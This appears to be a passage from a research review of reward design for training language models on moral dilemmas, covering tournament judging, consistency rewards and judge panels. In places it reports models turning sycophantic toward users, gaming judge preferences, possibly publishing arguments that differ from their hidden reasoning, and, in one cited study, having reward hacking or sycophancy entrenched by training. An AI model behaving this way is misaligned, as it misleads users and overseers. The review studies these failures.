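The researchers also compared the 31B judge with three experts in argumentation, and it agreed with each of them about as well as the experts agreed with one another. We can infer little about the rewards from this, because the 31B model never judged the tournament.

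Training also made the 4B model a less decisive judge. Afterwards, it left 47.3 per cent of the human-written pairs undecided, mostly because of presentation flips. But its accuracy hardly changed on the pairs it decided both before and after training.

### More "must", fewer concessions

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the policy's answers to the same dilemmas on its first and second passes through them. Of the 101 features of language and layout they measured, 58 changed in the same direction in all three training runs. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold text replaced headings and numbered lists. The policy used "because", "though" and "even if" less often and "thus" more often.

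The policy's use of words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", rose by about one standard deviation. Most of that increase came with longer answers, and adjusting for length reduces it to 0.26 standard deviations. In one answer about a state execution, the policy first wrote that dignity has unconditional worth because a person is a rational agent. On the second pass it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

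"Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, except under Kantian prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy became more prescriptive without becoming dogmatic. That interpretation may be too generous, because these words often express no doubt, as in "you can ask her doctor to join you". The decline in "though" and "even if" seems more informative, since writers use these words to admit points against their own conclusion.

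The judge's preferences explain much of the change. Words of obligation had the strongest association with reward within a group of any feature, even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to disregard writing style beyond what the fifteen standards required. Across all features, those that received more reward also tended to increase more (a correlation of 0.61).

The style was largely the same under all five ethical frameworks. Under Kantian prompts, the policy used less Kantian vocabulary after training, whereas An and Du's keyword reward would encourage more. The policy seems to have learned a way of delivering verdicts from the tournament, regardless of which theory the prompt assigned.

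### Steadier verdicts on MoralChoice

The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns are for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, a setup explained later in this section.

| | Before training | After training | Four targeted examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
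| Presentation flips, ambiguous cases | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Presentation flips, clear cases | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Ambiguity recognised | 16.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| Indirectness | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Fable accuracy | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

The first three rows come from MoralChoice. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset, which has 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. An and Du later drew on the ambiguous cases. One clear case is whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, and one ambiguous case is whether someone should help their terminally ill mother die when she is in constant pain and asks them to. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the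 two actions and counted how often the model's verdict changed. Training cut these presentation flips by more than half on ambiguous cases.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model became less sensitive to order. Its answers were partly random, so its verdict could change between two attempts even if order had no effect. If a model picks one action with probability p whatever the order, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With one answer per order, a model that always split 92 to 8 would show about 14 per cent flips, and one that split 97 to 3 would show about 6 per cent. The whole improvement could therefore come from the model choosing the same action more consistently across attempts. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling several answers to each version of a question and measuring uncertainty separately from inconsistency.

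The other MoralChoice results are mildly encouraging. After training, the model recognised ambiguity slightly more often in the cases written to be ambiguous, though still in fewer than one in five of them. It called only 3 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with 5 before training, so it hadn't become evasive about settled questions.

### Siding with the user on ELEPHANT

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy in personal advice, where a model can flatter users without agreeing with any false claim. Many of its prompts come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used three of ELEPHANT's measures.

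Indirectness, the share of replies that hedge or make vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance, fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. When the untrained 31B model scored the same replies, indirectness fell from 11.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Moral sycophancy is the share of conflicts in which the model sides with whoever is asking. Cheng's team took posts where forum users agreed that the writer was not at fault, then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A conflict counts towards this share if the model answers "not at fault" to both versions. The share barely changed, from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent, although the model had become much more direct.

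The rewritten stories inflate these rates somewhat. In a short student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52 per cent of the rewrites had lost important details, and that using only faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If a rewrite leaves out what the wrongdoer did, "not at fault" may be a fair reply. This problem affects the model both before and after training, so it probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The measure would suit the son's case less well, because he and his mother could disagree about his silence without either being at fault.

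Framing acceptance is the share of replies that adopt the user's assumptions without questioning them. If the son wrote that keeping quiet was the only kind thing to do, a reply that accepted his framing would advise him on how to keep quiet. This measure rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent when the model scored its own replies, and from 54.3 to 58.6 per cent when the 31B model scored them. Both sets of scores showed a rise, but the 31B model found framing acceptance eight to ten times as often, and the two models' scores for individual replies matched only slightly more often than chance.

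Accepting a user's framing isn't always a fault, since the user may have described the situation accurately. Cheng and colleagues found that human replies to general advice questions accepted the user's framing 60 per cent of the time. *FIGS* (2026), a later critique, scored replies written in six styles and found that the framing measure was high for correct replies as well as flattering ones. The increase after training is therefore better read as a warning sign than as a count of new mistakes.

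### Fables

In the third benchmark, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads each of 709 fables and picks its moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her to be grateful that she got her head out of his mouth unharmed. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". The wrong options include a moral from another fable with similar animals and one that a language model generated from only the beginning of the story.

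Accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, or about 22 fewer fables answered correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.5 to 4.8 points, so chance variation between fables is unlikely to explain it, although a second training run might have produced a different result.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe this as their only benchmark with unambiguously correct answers, but the answer key records what the storyteller meant, which is different from what is morally right. A reader could understand the wolf's fable and still think people should help the wicked without expecting thanks. The test is closer to reading comprehension. Marcuzzo and colleagues also warn that the fables and their morals were probably in most models' training data. The lower score suggests that training slightly damaged the model's ability to interpret a story, which would matter for moral advice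 too.

### Changing the training

Two further runs each changed one part of the method. One replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas that a model had invented. The other removed the masking, so the reward and the length penalty also acted on the hidden reasoning.

Both runs came within about a point of the main run on presentation flips. The run trained on invented dilemmas reproduced most of the new style at nearly full strength, so the style did not come from nineteenth-century prose. In the run without masking, style changed less and fable accuracy fell less, but framing acceptance was 5.8 points higher than in the main run.

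Both runs were also more sycophantic than the main one, by 3.7 points without masking and 4.6 with invented dilemmas. Each version was trained only once, so the main run's lower rate may be due to chance rather than to the novels and the masking. Averaged over all three runs, moral sycophancy was about 1.5 points higher than before training.

Masking also shortened the model's hidden reasoning, from 392 to 265 words in the main run, and lengthened its visible arguments, from 780 to 1,078. The length penalty couldn't prevent the longer arguments because all the answers in a group grew together. The arguments also shared fewer words with the preceding reasoning. This gives a developer less assurance that the published argument explains the verdict, though it doesn't prove that the model was giving reasons it hadn't used. Removing the masking made the reasoning 47 per cent longer, but this did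 not make that model more likely to question users' assumptions.

### Four examples instead of training

The researchers also tried to get similar behaviour without training, by putting four worked examples in the model's prompt. The ELEPHANT examples avoided flattery, and the MoralChoice examples were meant to keep verdicts steady when the presentation changed.

These targeted examples reduced presentation flips to 2.1 per cent and moral sycophancy to 26.8 per cent, both lower than with the tournament. But framing acceptance rose to 29.0 per cent, and the model labelled 32 of the 587 clear cases irresolvable. Even random examples lowered presentation flips to 4.3 per cent, but framing acceptance reached 81.4 per cent and the model labelled 103 clear cases irresolvable.

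A developer who measured only presentation flips would rank the random examples above the tournament, even though the random examples made the model much worse on settled cases. Four examples were enough to produce steady verdicts, which suggests that the untrained model was already capable of them.

### Why accept the user's premises?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach a verdict, and that the easiest premise to base it on is the one the user supplied. The prompting results fit this account, because the examples made the model more direct and more accepting of users' framing. Research on mathematics supports the general idea. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, rewarded models for correct answers to solvable problems, and the models almost stopped refusing problems with missing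 information. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found that similar training lowered a model's score for handling missing premises from 22.8 to 8.7.

This explanation fits less well with one result from the main trained model, in which replies that accepted the user's framing followed longer hidden reasoning (an average of 407 words, compared with 319 for the others). If the model adopted the user's premise because doing so saves effort, those replies should have needed less reasoning. The model may have used the extra words to build a case on the user's assumptions, or difficult posts may have led to both longer reasoning and more acceptance. The researchers have not tested whether framing acceptance rises along with decisiveness during training, as their account predicts.

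The training prompts may also explain why the policy became more likely to accept a dilemma's framing. Each prompt presented the facts as given and asked for a resolution, so the policy had little to gain by questioning whether the framing was fair to everyone involved. It might have learned to accept the framing even if the judge had preferred tentative conclusions. A developer could test this by keeping the prompts and rewarding tentative conclusions. If framing acceptance still rose, rewarding firm verdicts would not be the main cause.

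The experiment also does not show whether good arguments lead to good judgments. No one rated the trained model's arguments, so they may have become more appealing to the judge without becoming better. All the runs used the same 4B model as policy and judge. None used a fixed outside judge, such as the 31B model, for comparison, so the new style might come from self-judging or from pairwise comparison in general. A larger model might also respond differently.

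If missing or slanted premises are part of the problem, training could include them. When Shi and colleagues made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, one Llama model went from refusing none of the unanswerable test problems to refusing 75 per cent. Tong and colleagues used a finer scale for problems with a missing premise:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
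| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on it | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the information silently | −1.0 |

On this scale, asking the son whether his mother still feels the same would earn 1.0. Advising him to tell her if she now wants to know, and otherwise to wait, would earn 0.6. The firm verdict might earn −1.0 because it leaves out what she wants now.

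The scale works in mathematics because the missing fact would settle the problem. The mother's wishes might settle the son's question too, but people still disagree about some dilemmas when they know all the facts. A policy rewarded most for asking for more information might keep asking in those cases, when the user has nothing more to tell it.

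## Rewarding consistent judgments

A consistency reward compares a policy's answers with one another instead of with an answer key or a checklist. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got more consistent verdicts as a by-product of their tournament, but moral judgment did not improve. A developer who rewards consistency directly has to decide what should match across answers, because some versions of this reward, but not all, remove the policy's uncertainty.

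### What should agree with what

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for such rewards. A consistency function takes two related prompts and the model's answers to them. It returns 0 if the answers have the required relation and −1 if they don't. Depending on the pair of prompts, the answers should either be the same or differ in a predictable way.

| What changes | Why agreement might matter | When a difference is justified |
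|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated samples) | People with the same problem shouldn't get opposite advice by luck | The reasons are close and support either verdict |
| Order of the options | Order is not a reason for either option | Almost never |
| Wording | The facts are the same | The new wording adds a fact or shows what the user cares about |
| Who tells the story | The same conduct deserves the same judgment | The roles carry different duties |
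| The case, with the principle held fixed | A reason that counts once should count again | The cases differ in a way that matters morally |

When role reversal changes the narrator, the blame should stay with the same person, so the correct label may have to change. "Matching" judgments therefore can't just mean identical labels. A model that tells both people in a quarrel "you are not at fault", as in the test for moral sycophancy, repeats its words but may contradict itself.

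Agreement on principles is the hardest to reward because someone has to decide which cases are alike, and that is often the moral question itself. In both the son's original question and the version where he hides the prognosis to protect his inheritance, the mother has asked not to hear bad news. A reward for giving the same verdict on both would penalise a model for judging them differently because of the son's motive.

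### Why rewarding agreement removes doubt

Suppose a policy tells the son to speak with probability p and to keep silent otherwise. Two independent answers agree if both recommend speaking or both recommend silence:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Agreement is lowest at an even split and highest at certainty, so rewarding it pushes p away from one half. Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse the same reward for any number of possible answers in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* Each answer earns the probability that another sample would match it. At p = 0.6, "tell her" earns 0.6 and "stay silent" earns 0.4, against an average of 0.52. Training therefore makes "tell her" more likely, which raises its reward further. A policy that started at p = 0.4 would move towards always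 recommending silence, since the reward depends on how likely each verdict is and not on the reasons for it.

Developers often reward answers that match the majority answer in their group. With GRPO, this strongly reinforces the majority answer even when the vote is close. If nine of sixteen answers are "tell her", each of those nine gets an advantage of +0.88 and each of the other seven gets −1.13.

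If a program extracts only the verdict from each answer, a policy that always picks the same verdict earns the full consistency reward, whether it states that verdict firmly or as a reasoned leaning. If the program also accepts "no verdict" as an answer, a policy that always refuses earns the full reward too. Pres and colleagues warn of such degenerate solutions, including models that become overly conservative to avoid contradicting themselves. They suggest combining the consistency reward with ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers.

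A developer can also reward answers for agreeing on a stated degree of confidence. If every answer says "I lean about 60–40 towards telling her", the answers agree completely and still express doubt. But they would agree just as well if they all said 95–5, so this reward lets a model express uncertainty but doesn't make its stated confidence accurate.

### Matching probabilities instead of verdicts

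Another way to preserve doubt is to compare probabilities across two wordings of a question. Let p₁ be the probability of "tell her" under the first wording and p₂ its probability under the second. The developer applies this penalty:

penalty = (p₁ − p₂)²

A policy at 0.6 under both wordings incurs no penalty, so the penalty doesn't push it to become more certain. A policy at 0.8 under one wording and 0.4 under the other incurs a penalty of 0.16. Moving both values to 0.6 would remove the penalty, but so would moving both to 1, because the penalty doesn't favour any particular shared value. Pres and colleagues mention recent methods that compare rates of behaviour across prompts in this way.

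Estimating the probabilities from only a few answers is risky. With one answer per wording, the observed difference is 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they don't, so the penalty again rewards agreement. Adding more answers reduces the problem slowly. With eight per wording and a true probability of 0.6 under both, the squared difference between the observed shares still averages 0.06 by chance. A real difference of ten percentage points would add only 0.01. A policy could reduce this chance difference by becoming more certain, so the developer should subtract an estimate of it before using the penalty.

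Sampling noise also inflates presentation flips, as it may have done in the tournament's results. At p = 0.6, a policy with no order bias still flips in 48 per cent of independent pairs. If the policy instead recommends telling her 70 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, it flips in 50 per cent of pairs. An order bias of 20 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only two points.

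Repeating each version separates the two effects:

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within each order = (p₁ − p₂)²

In the biased example, two answers disagree 50 per cent of the time when they come from different orders and 46 per cent when they come from the same order. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point (0.2) bias. Answers from the policy without order bias would disagree 48 per cent of the time in both cases.

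Researchers can also remove sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next word every time. However, this hides the size of the bias. A model whose preference for one answer moves from 51 to 49 per cent would flip every time, while one whose preference moves from 95 to 55 per cent would never flip.

### How inconsistent are models?

Early evidence comes from *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), which used two language models to write 1,730 dilemmas where two good values conflict, such as truth and loyalty. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. Twenty models then answered each dilemma in four forms at temperature 0. In two forms, the model chose between the actions, and in the other two, it judged whether the first action was better than the second. Each pair of forms covered both orders of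 the actions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same option in both orders of the direct question 96.1 per cent of the time, and gave matching answers to all four forms 82.7 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 94.8 and 68.7 per cent. Four answers are less likely to all match than two, but the drop for GPT-3.5 is large enough to suggest that changing the form of a question mattered more than reordering its options.

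Yuan and colleagues also added bad consequences to the action a model had chosen and good ones to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6 per cent of dilemmas and Qwen2-7B in 31.9 per cent. They interpret the models that changed less often as closer to deontology. Those models may also have been too rigid, since a new consequence can be a good reason to change one's mind. For example, if the son learned that his mother would refuse a treatment she would otherwise want, a model that had advised silence should at least reconsider.

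A larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that supplied many of ELEPHANT's prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways while trying to keep the conflict the same. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. On a smaller sample, the researchers left the posts unchanged and varied the instructions.

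| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| New point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Post sent without instructions | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured sampling noise by running the original posts three times, and the three verdicts differed for 8.3 per cent of posts on average. They conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within this noise. This comparison makes the models look too stable, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from their majority. If a model gives one verdict 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, three runs disagree about 14 per cent of the time, but a new run differs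 from the majority of three only about 6 per cent of the time. Small edits therefore probably had some real effect. For GPT-4.1, they changed 7.3 per cent of verdicts, while the three runs of the original posts disagreed for only 3.9 per cent.

The effect of point of view is much too large to be noise, but the label is slightly misleading. The original posts were already in the first person, yet rewriting them as first-person dilemmas without the forum's vocabulary changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for a third-person version. Most of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's style, perhaps because the models associate that style with the forum's way of assigning blame.

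The 55 per cent figure is also uncertain, because some of the apparent changes are probably classification errors. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model converted into a verdict. Two people who did the same conversion agreed on only 66 per cent of a sample. Still, the models clearly behaved differently, blaming the narrator in 38.2 per cent of cases when asked for a verdict first and in 9.2 per cent when given only the post.

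A small change in wording can change a model's verdict. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models at first said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The new sentence adds no information about what he did, though it could be weak evidence about his attitude.

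Verdicts that spread the blame were the least stable. When a model's usual verdict was that no one was at fault, 54 per cent of verdicts changed after the edits, compared with 8.9 per cent when it blamed the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change after an edit on posts where the model's answers varied between repeated runs. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 in the analysis that used separate runs for each, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71.

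Variation between a model's answers carries information about which cases are close, and rewarding agreement during training would remove much of that variation. A developer who later sampled several answers to find out whether the son's question was contested might get the same verdict every time and conclude that the question was settled.

In a much smaller study, *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report the most striking figure, contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three moral theories, 36 in all, and gave them to three small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs for conflicts.

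The 78 per cent figure represents seven of nine pairs of answers, all about one scenario with prompts written in the style of deontology. In that scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. Across all four scenarios, the average was 25 per cent for deontology and 22 per cent for utilitarianism.

Even those figures may overstate the contradictions, because the prompts differ in emphasis as well as wording. One describes lying as a violation of a universal duty, another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting a vulnerable person, and each asks whether this is morally correct. A model could reasonably emphasise different things in its answers. In the paper's worked example, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B is that the right choice depends on motives and consequences,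 and another is that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers count this as an inconsistency because the two statements aren't equivalent, but they could both be true. A reward based on this test would teach a model to repeat the same formula whatever the user emphasised.

### Majority votes as rewards

The best evidence on training with agreement rewards comes from mathematics, with some from science and general knowledge. Problems in these fields have answer keys, so researchers can train without the key and then use it to check whether the majority answer was right.

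*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on test questions without seeing their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

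Majority votes can work well in mathematics because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers often differ from one another while correct answers agree. In a moral dilemma with only two options, any wrong answers agree too. If the policy recommends telling the mother 60 per cent of the time, this may reflect the weight of the reasons, but it may also reflect the wording of the prompt or what was common in the training text.

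Later work found that the gains don't last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on self-agreement at first rivalled training on true answers, but the models then began to optimise agreement and became less accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reported the same rise and fall in performance with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model's uncertainty also fell faster under majority rewards than under true answers. Performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps even with the most stable settings tested.

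He and colleagues also prove where this training leads. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. For a single round of training, they give an upper limit on the winner's new probability:

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from each round's starting policy. With β = 1, a policy that recommends telling the mother 60 per cent of the time could reach 80 per cent after one round, 92 after two and 97 after three. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

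In a related test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of using a vote. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it had preferred at the start, whether or not that answer was right.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, and the most common answer may be wrong. More samples reduce only the first kind, and without outside supervision a developer generally can't detect the second. For the son's question at p = 0.6, "tell her" would win about 79 per cent of majority votes of 15 answers and 95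 per cent of those of 63. The larger vote pushes the policy more reliably towards its existing preference, without any better grounds for it. Unlike repeated samples from one policy, votes from different judges might bring in some independent opinion.

### Keeping minority answers

A reward based on majority vote, like one for matching public opinion, does not account for how good the losing answers are. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection for reasoning problems, where the correct answer is sometimes in the minority.

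Hwang and Hwang studied ways to keep minority answers alive. Raising the temperature only changes how quickly the policy collapses onto one answer. A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. The bonus for an answer is:

bonus = −c × log(share of the group that gave this answer)

Suppose seven of eight answers tell the son to speak and one recommends silence. With c = 0.6, each majority answer gets 1 for winning the vote and a bonus of 0.08. The lone answer gets nothing from the vote but a bonus of 1.25, so training now makes silence more likely. With this split, majority and minority answers get the same total reward when c is about 0.51, which is also the threshold that Hwang and Hwang derive for preventing collapse. For these values of c to work, the developer has to add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because a bonus added afterwards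 has to be two to three times as large.

They tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps of ordinary majority training, between 66 and 79 per cent of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer. With the bonus, at most 2 per cent had. The bonus raised the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts from 56.1 to 71.0 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt from 48.1 to 36.5 per cent.

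For moral advice, that trade might be worth making during training, since a developer may care more about keeping arguments for both verdicts than about concentrating on one. But the bonus depends only on rarity, so it rewards a foolish reason for silence as much as a thoughtful one, and on settled cases it would also preserve bad verdicts. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a method that treats all answers alike can't change which one leads, so it preserves the minority view but can't move it into the lead, even when that view has the better arguments.

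Another approach uses reworded questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that supervision from different views of the same data makes training on reasoning problems more stable. In the formula that He and colleagues give for one such method, Co-Reward, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version.

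If most answers favour telling the mother under one wording and staying silent under the other, each verdict earns one point, so the reward favours neither. If most answers favour telling her under both wordings, even at 55 per cent, that verdict earns two points and silence earns none. The method avoids reinforcing a preference that depends on the wording, but it still turns a slight, stable preference into a certain one.

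### Coherence and its limits

There is a good moral case for consistency as a check on bias, and it is one of the few tests that can expose a mistake on a question with no answer key. Suppose a model advises sons to tell their dying mothers the truth but advises daughters to keep silent, in otherwise identical stories. Unless someone can explain why the child's sex matters, at least one piece of advice is wrong, even if we don't know which.

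The philosophical source of this idea is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. A person starts with considered judgments about particular cases, made calmly and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either one, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. In the wide version, the person also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

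For example, the son might begin with the principle that people's wishes about what they are told should always be respected, which supports silence. In the inheritance case, the same principle would let him hide the prognosis for his own gain. Nearly everyone is surer that this is wrong than that the principle is right, so he should revise the principle. He might decide that a wish not to know deserves respect when silence serves the person who made it. This also helps with the original question, because he now has to ask whether silence still serves his mother.

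A majority reward leaves out most of this process. It makes the most common verdict more common, but does not require the policy to state a principle or consider an objection. A reward for fit between stated principles and verdicts would capture more of the process, but a policy could earn it by keeping the crude principle and approving of the inheritance plan. A developer can prevent this by treating the inheritance case as settled, fixing its verdict, and rewarding consistency with it. The policy then has to change the principle.

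The main objection to reflective equilibrium also applies to these rewards. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs fit together doesn't justify them unless some were credible to begin with. A thorough bigot can hold a coherent view, and may become more consistent by giving up the few decent judgments that conflict with it. Defenders reply that the method starts from considered judgments, not from any belief someone happens to have, and that the wide version exposes those judgments to outside criticism. A policy rewarded for agreeing with itself has neither safeguard. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such training for reasoning, similarly notes that consensus doesn't independently guarantee correctness.

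*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides experimental evidence for this worry. It applied consistency training to models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviors. The training reduced some brittle behaviors, including reward hacking, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy. The paper recommends correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. Ordinary models may respond differently, since their faults aren't introduced deliberately.

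This result seems to conflict with Pres and colleagues, who present sycophancy as a failure of consistency that training could correct. Whether rewarding consistency reduces sycophancy depends largely on which prompts the developer pairs. If both versions of the son's question say that he thinks silence is kindest, a policy that agrees with him both times is consistent. If one version says he favours silence and the other says he favours telling her, a policy that agrees with him each time contradicts itself and loses the reward. But penalising only opposite verdicts could still teach the policy to give every son the same recommendation with complete certainty. To penalise flattery but not doubt, the developer could compare how often the policy recommends telling her under each version, correcting for sampling noise.

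## Panels of AI judges

Repeated votes from one policy mostly amplify the preference it already has. A panel instead collects scores from several judges, in the hope that their mistakes and moral leanings differ enough to offset one another. The formula that combines the scores matters as much as how alike the judges are, because it can decide whether training favours firm answers or answers that leave the dilemma open.

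### Why use more than one judge?

A judge's scores vary from one run to the next. A developer can reduce that noise without a panel by running one judge repeatedly and averaging its scores, but this can't correct a consistent moral leaning. If a judge always gives honesty more weight than the mother's wishes, its average score for the son's question will reflect that bias however many times it runs.

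Judges also tend to favour answers like their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

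A judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it will probably accept a mistake it would make itself. Similarly, a judge that would tell the mother may find arguments for telling her more convincing. GRPO cancels a judge's general preference for the policy's style, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and the preference raises the group's average along with every score. A preference for answers that share the judge's verdict doesn't cancel, because it raises some scores in the group more than others.

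Pat Verga and colleagues argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), where panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, and that a panel can beat the average judge but lose to the best one.

A second design uses only one model and assigns it a different moral theory in each prompt. This guarantees that both duty and consequences are represented on the panel, but the judges still share one model's habits. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues prompted their policy with five ethical frameworks, it developed much the same style under all of them. A prompt may change the principles a judge cites without changing which wording it prefers. In a third design, the judges read one another's assessments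 before they give their final scores.

### How the combining rule sets the push

Three judges might split on the son's question. Two judge mainly by consequences and favor telling his mother so that she can plan. The third judges mainly by duties and gives most weight to her request not to hear bad news.

| | Consequences | Consequences | Duty | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
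| Firm: tell her | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Firm: stay silent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The firm "tell her" answer scores highest under the mean and the median, while the open answer scores highest under the minimum. If these three answers form a GRPO group, "tell her" gets an advantage of +1.02 under the mean and −0.71 under the minimum, and the open answer gets +0.34 and +1.41.

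With one of the consequence-minded judges removed, both firm verdicts average 0.55, so the open answer, still at 0.60, now has the highest mean. Its lead is much smaller than under the minimum, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its advantage is again +1.41.

More generally, if a share w of the judges are consequence-minded, "tell her" has a mean score of 0.2 + 0.7w. "Tell her" beats the open answer when w is above 57 per cent, and "stay silent" beats it when w is below 43 per cent, so the open answer has the highest mean only when the panel is split almost evenly. If each judge gave the open answer 0.5 instead of 0.6, one of the firm verdicts would have the highest mean whatever the split.

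Using the lowest score as the reward protects every viewpoint on the panel, because an answer can't score well if any judge finds it unacceptable. But it can also reward bland compromise. An answer that leans towards telling her and gives reasons might score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, because the duty-minded judge likes its doubt but dislikes its recommendation. Its mean of 0.70 is the highest of all the answers. Under the minimum, it gets 0.5 and loses to an answer that only surveys the arguments, which every judge rates at 0.6.

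Taking the minimum score also gives each judge a veto, which is dangerous on settled cases. When the son wants to hide the prognosis to protect his inheritance, two judges might score a firm condemnation 0.9, while the third applies the mother's request literally and scores it 0.3. If all three score a survey of views 0.4, the survey earns the higher reward. Larger panels make this more likely because they have more judges who might misread the case.

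A developer can choose something in between by subtracting part of the judges' disagreement from the mean:

reward = mean − k × standard deviation of the judges' scores

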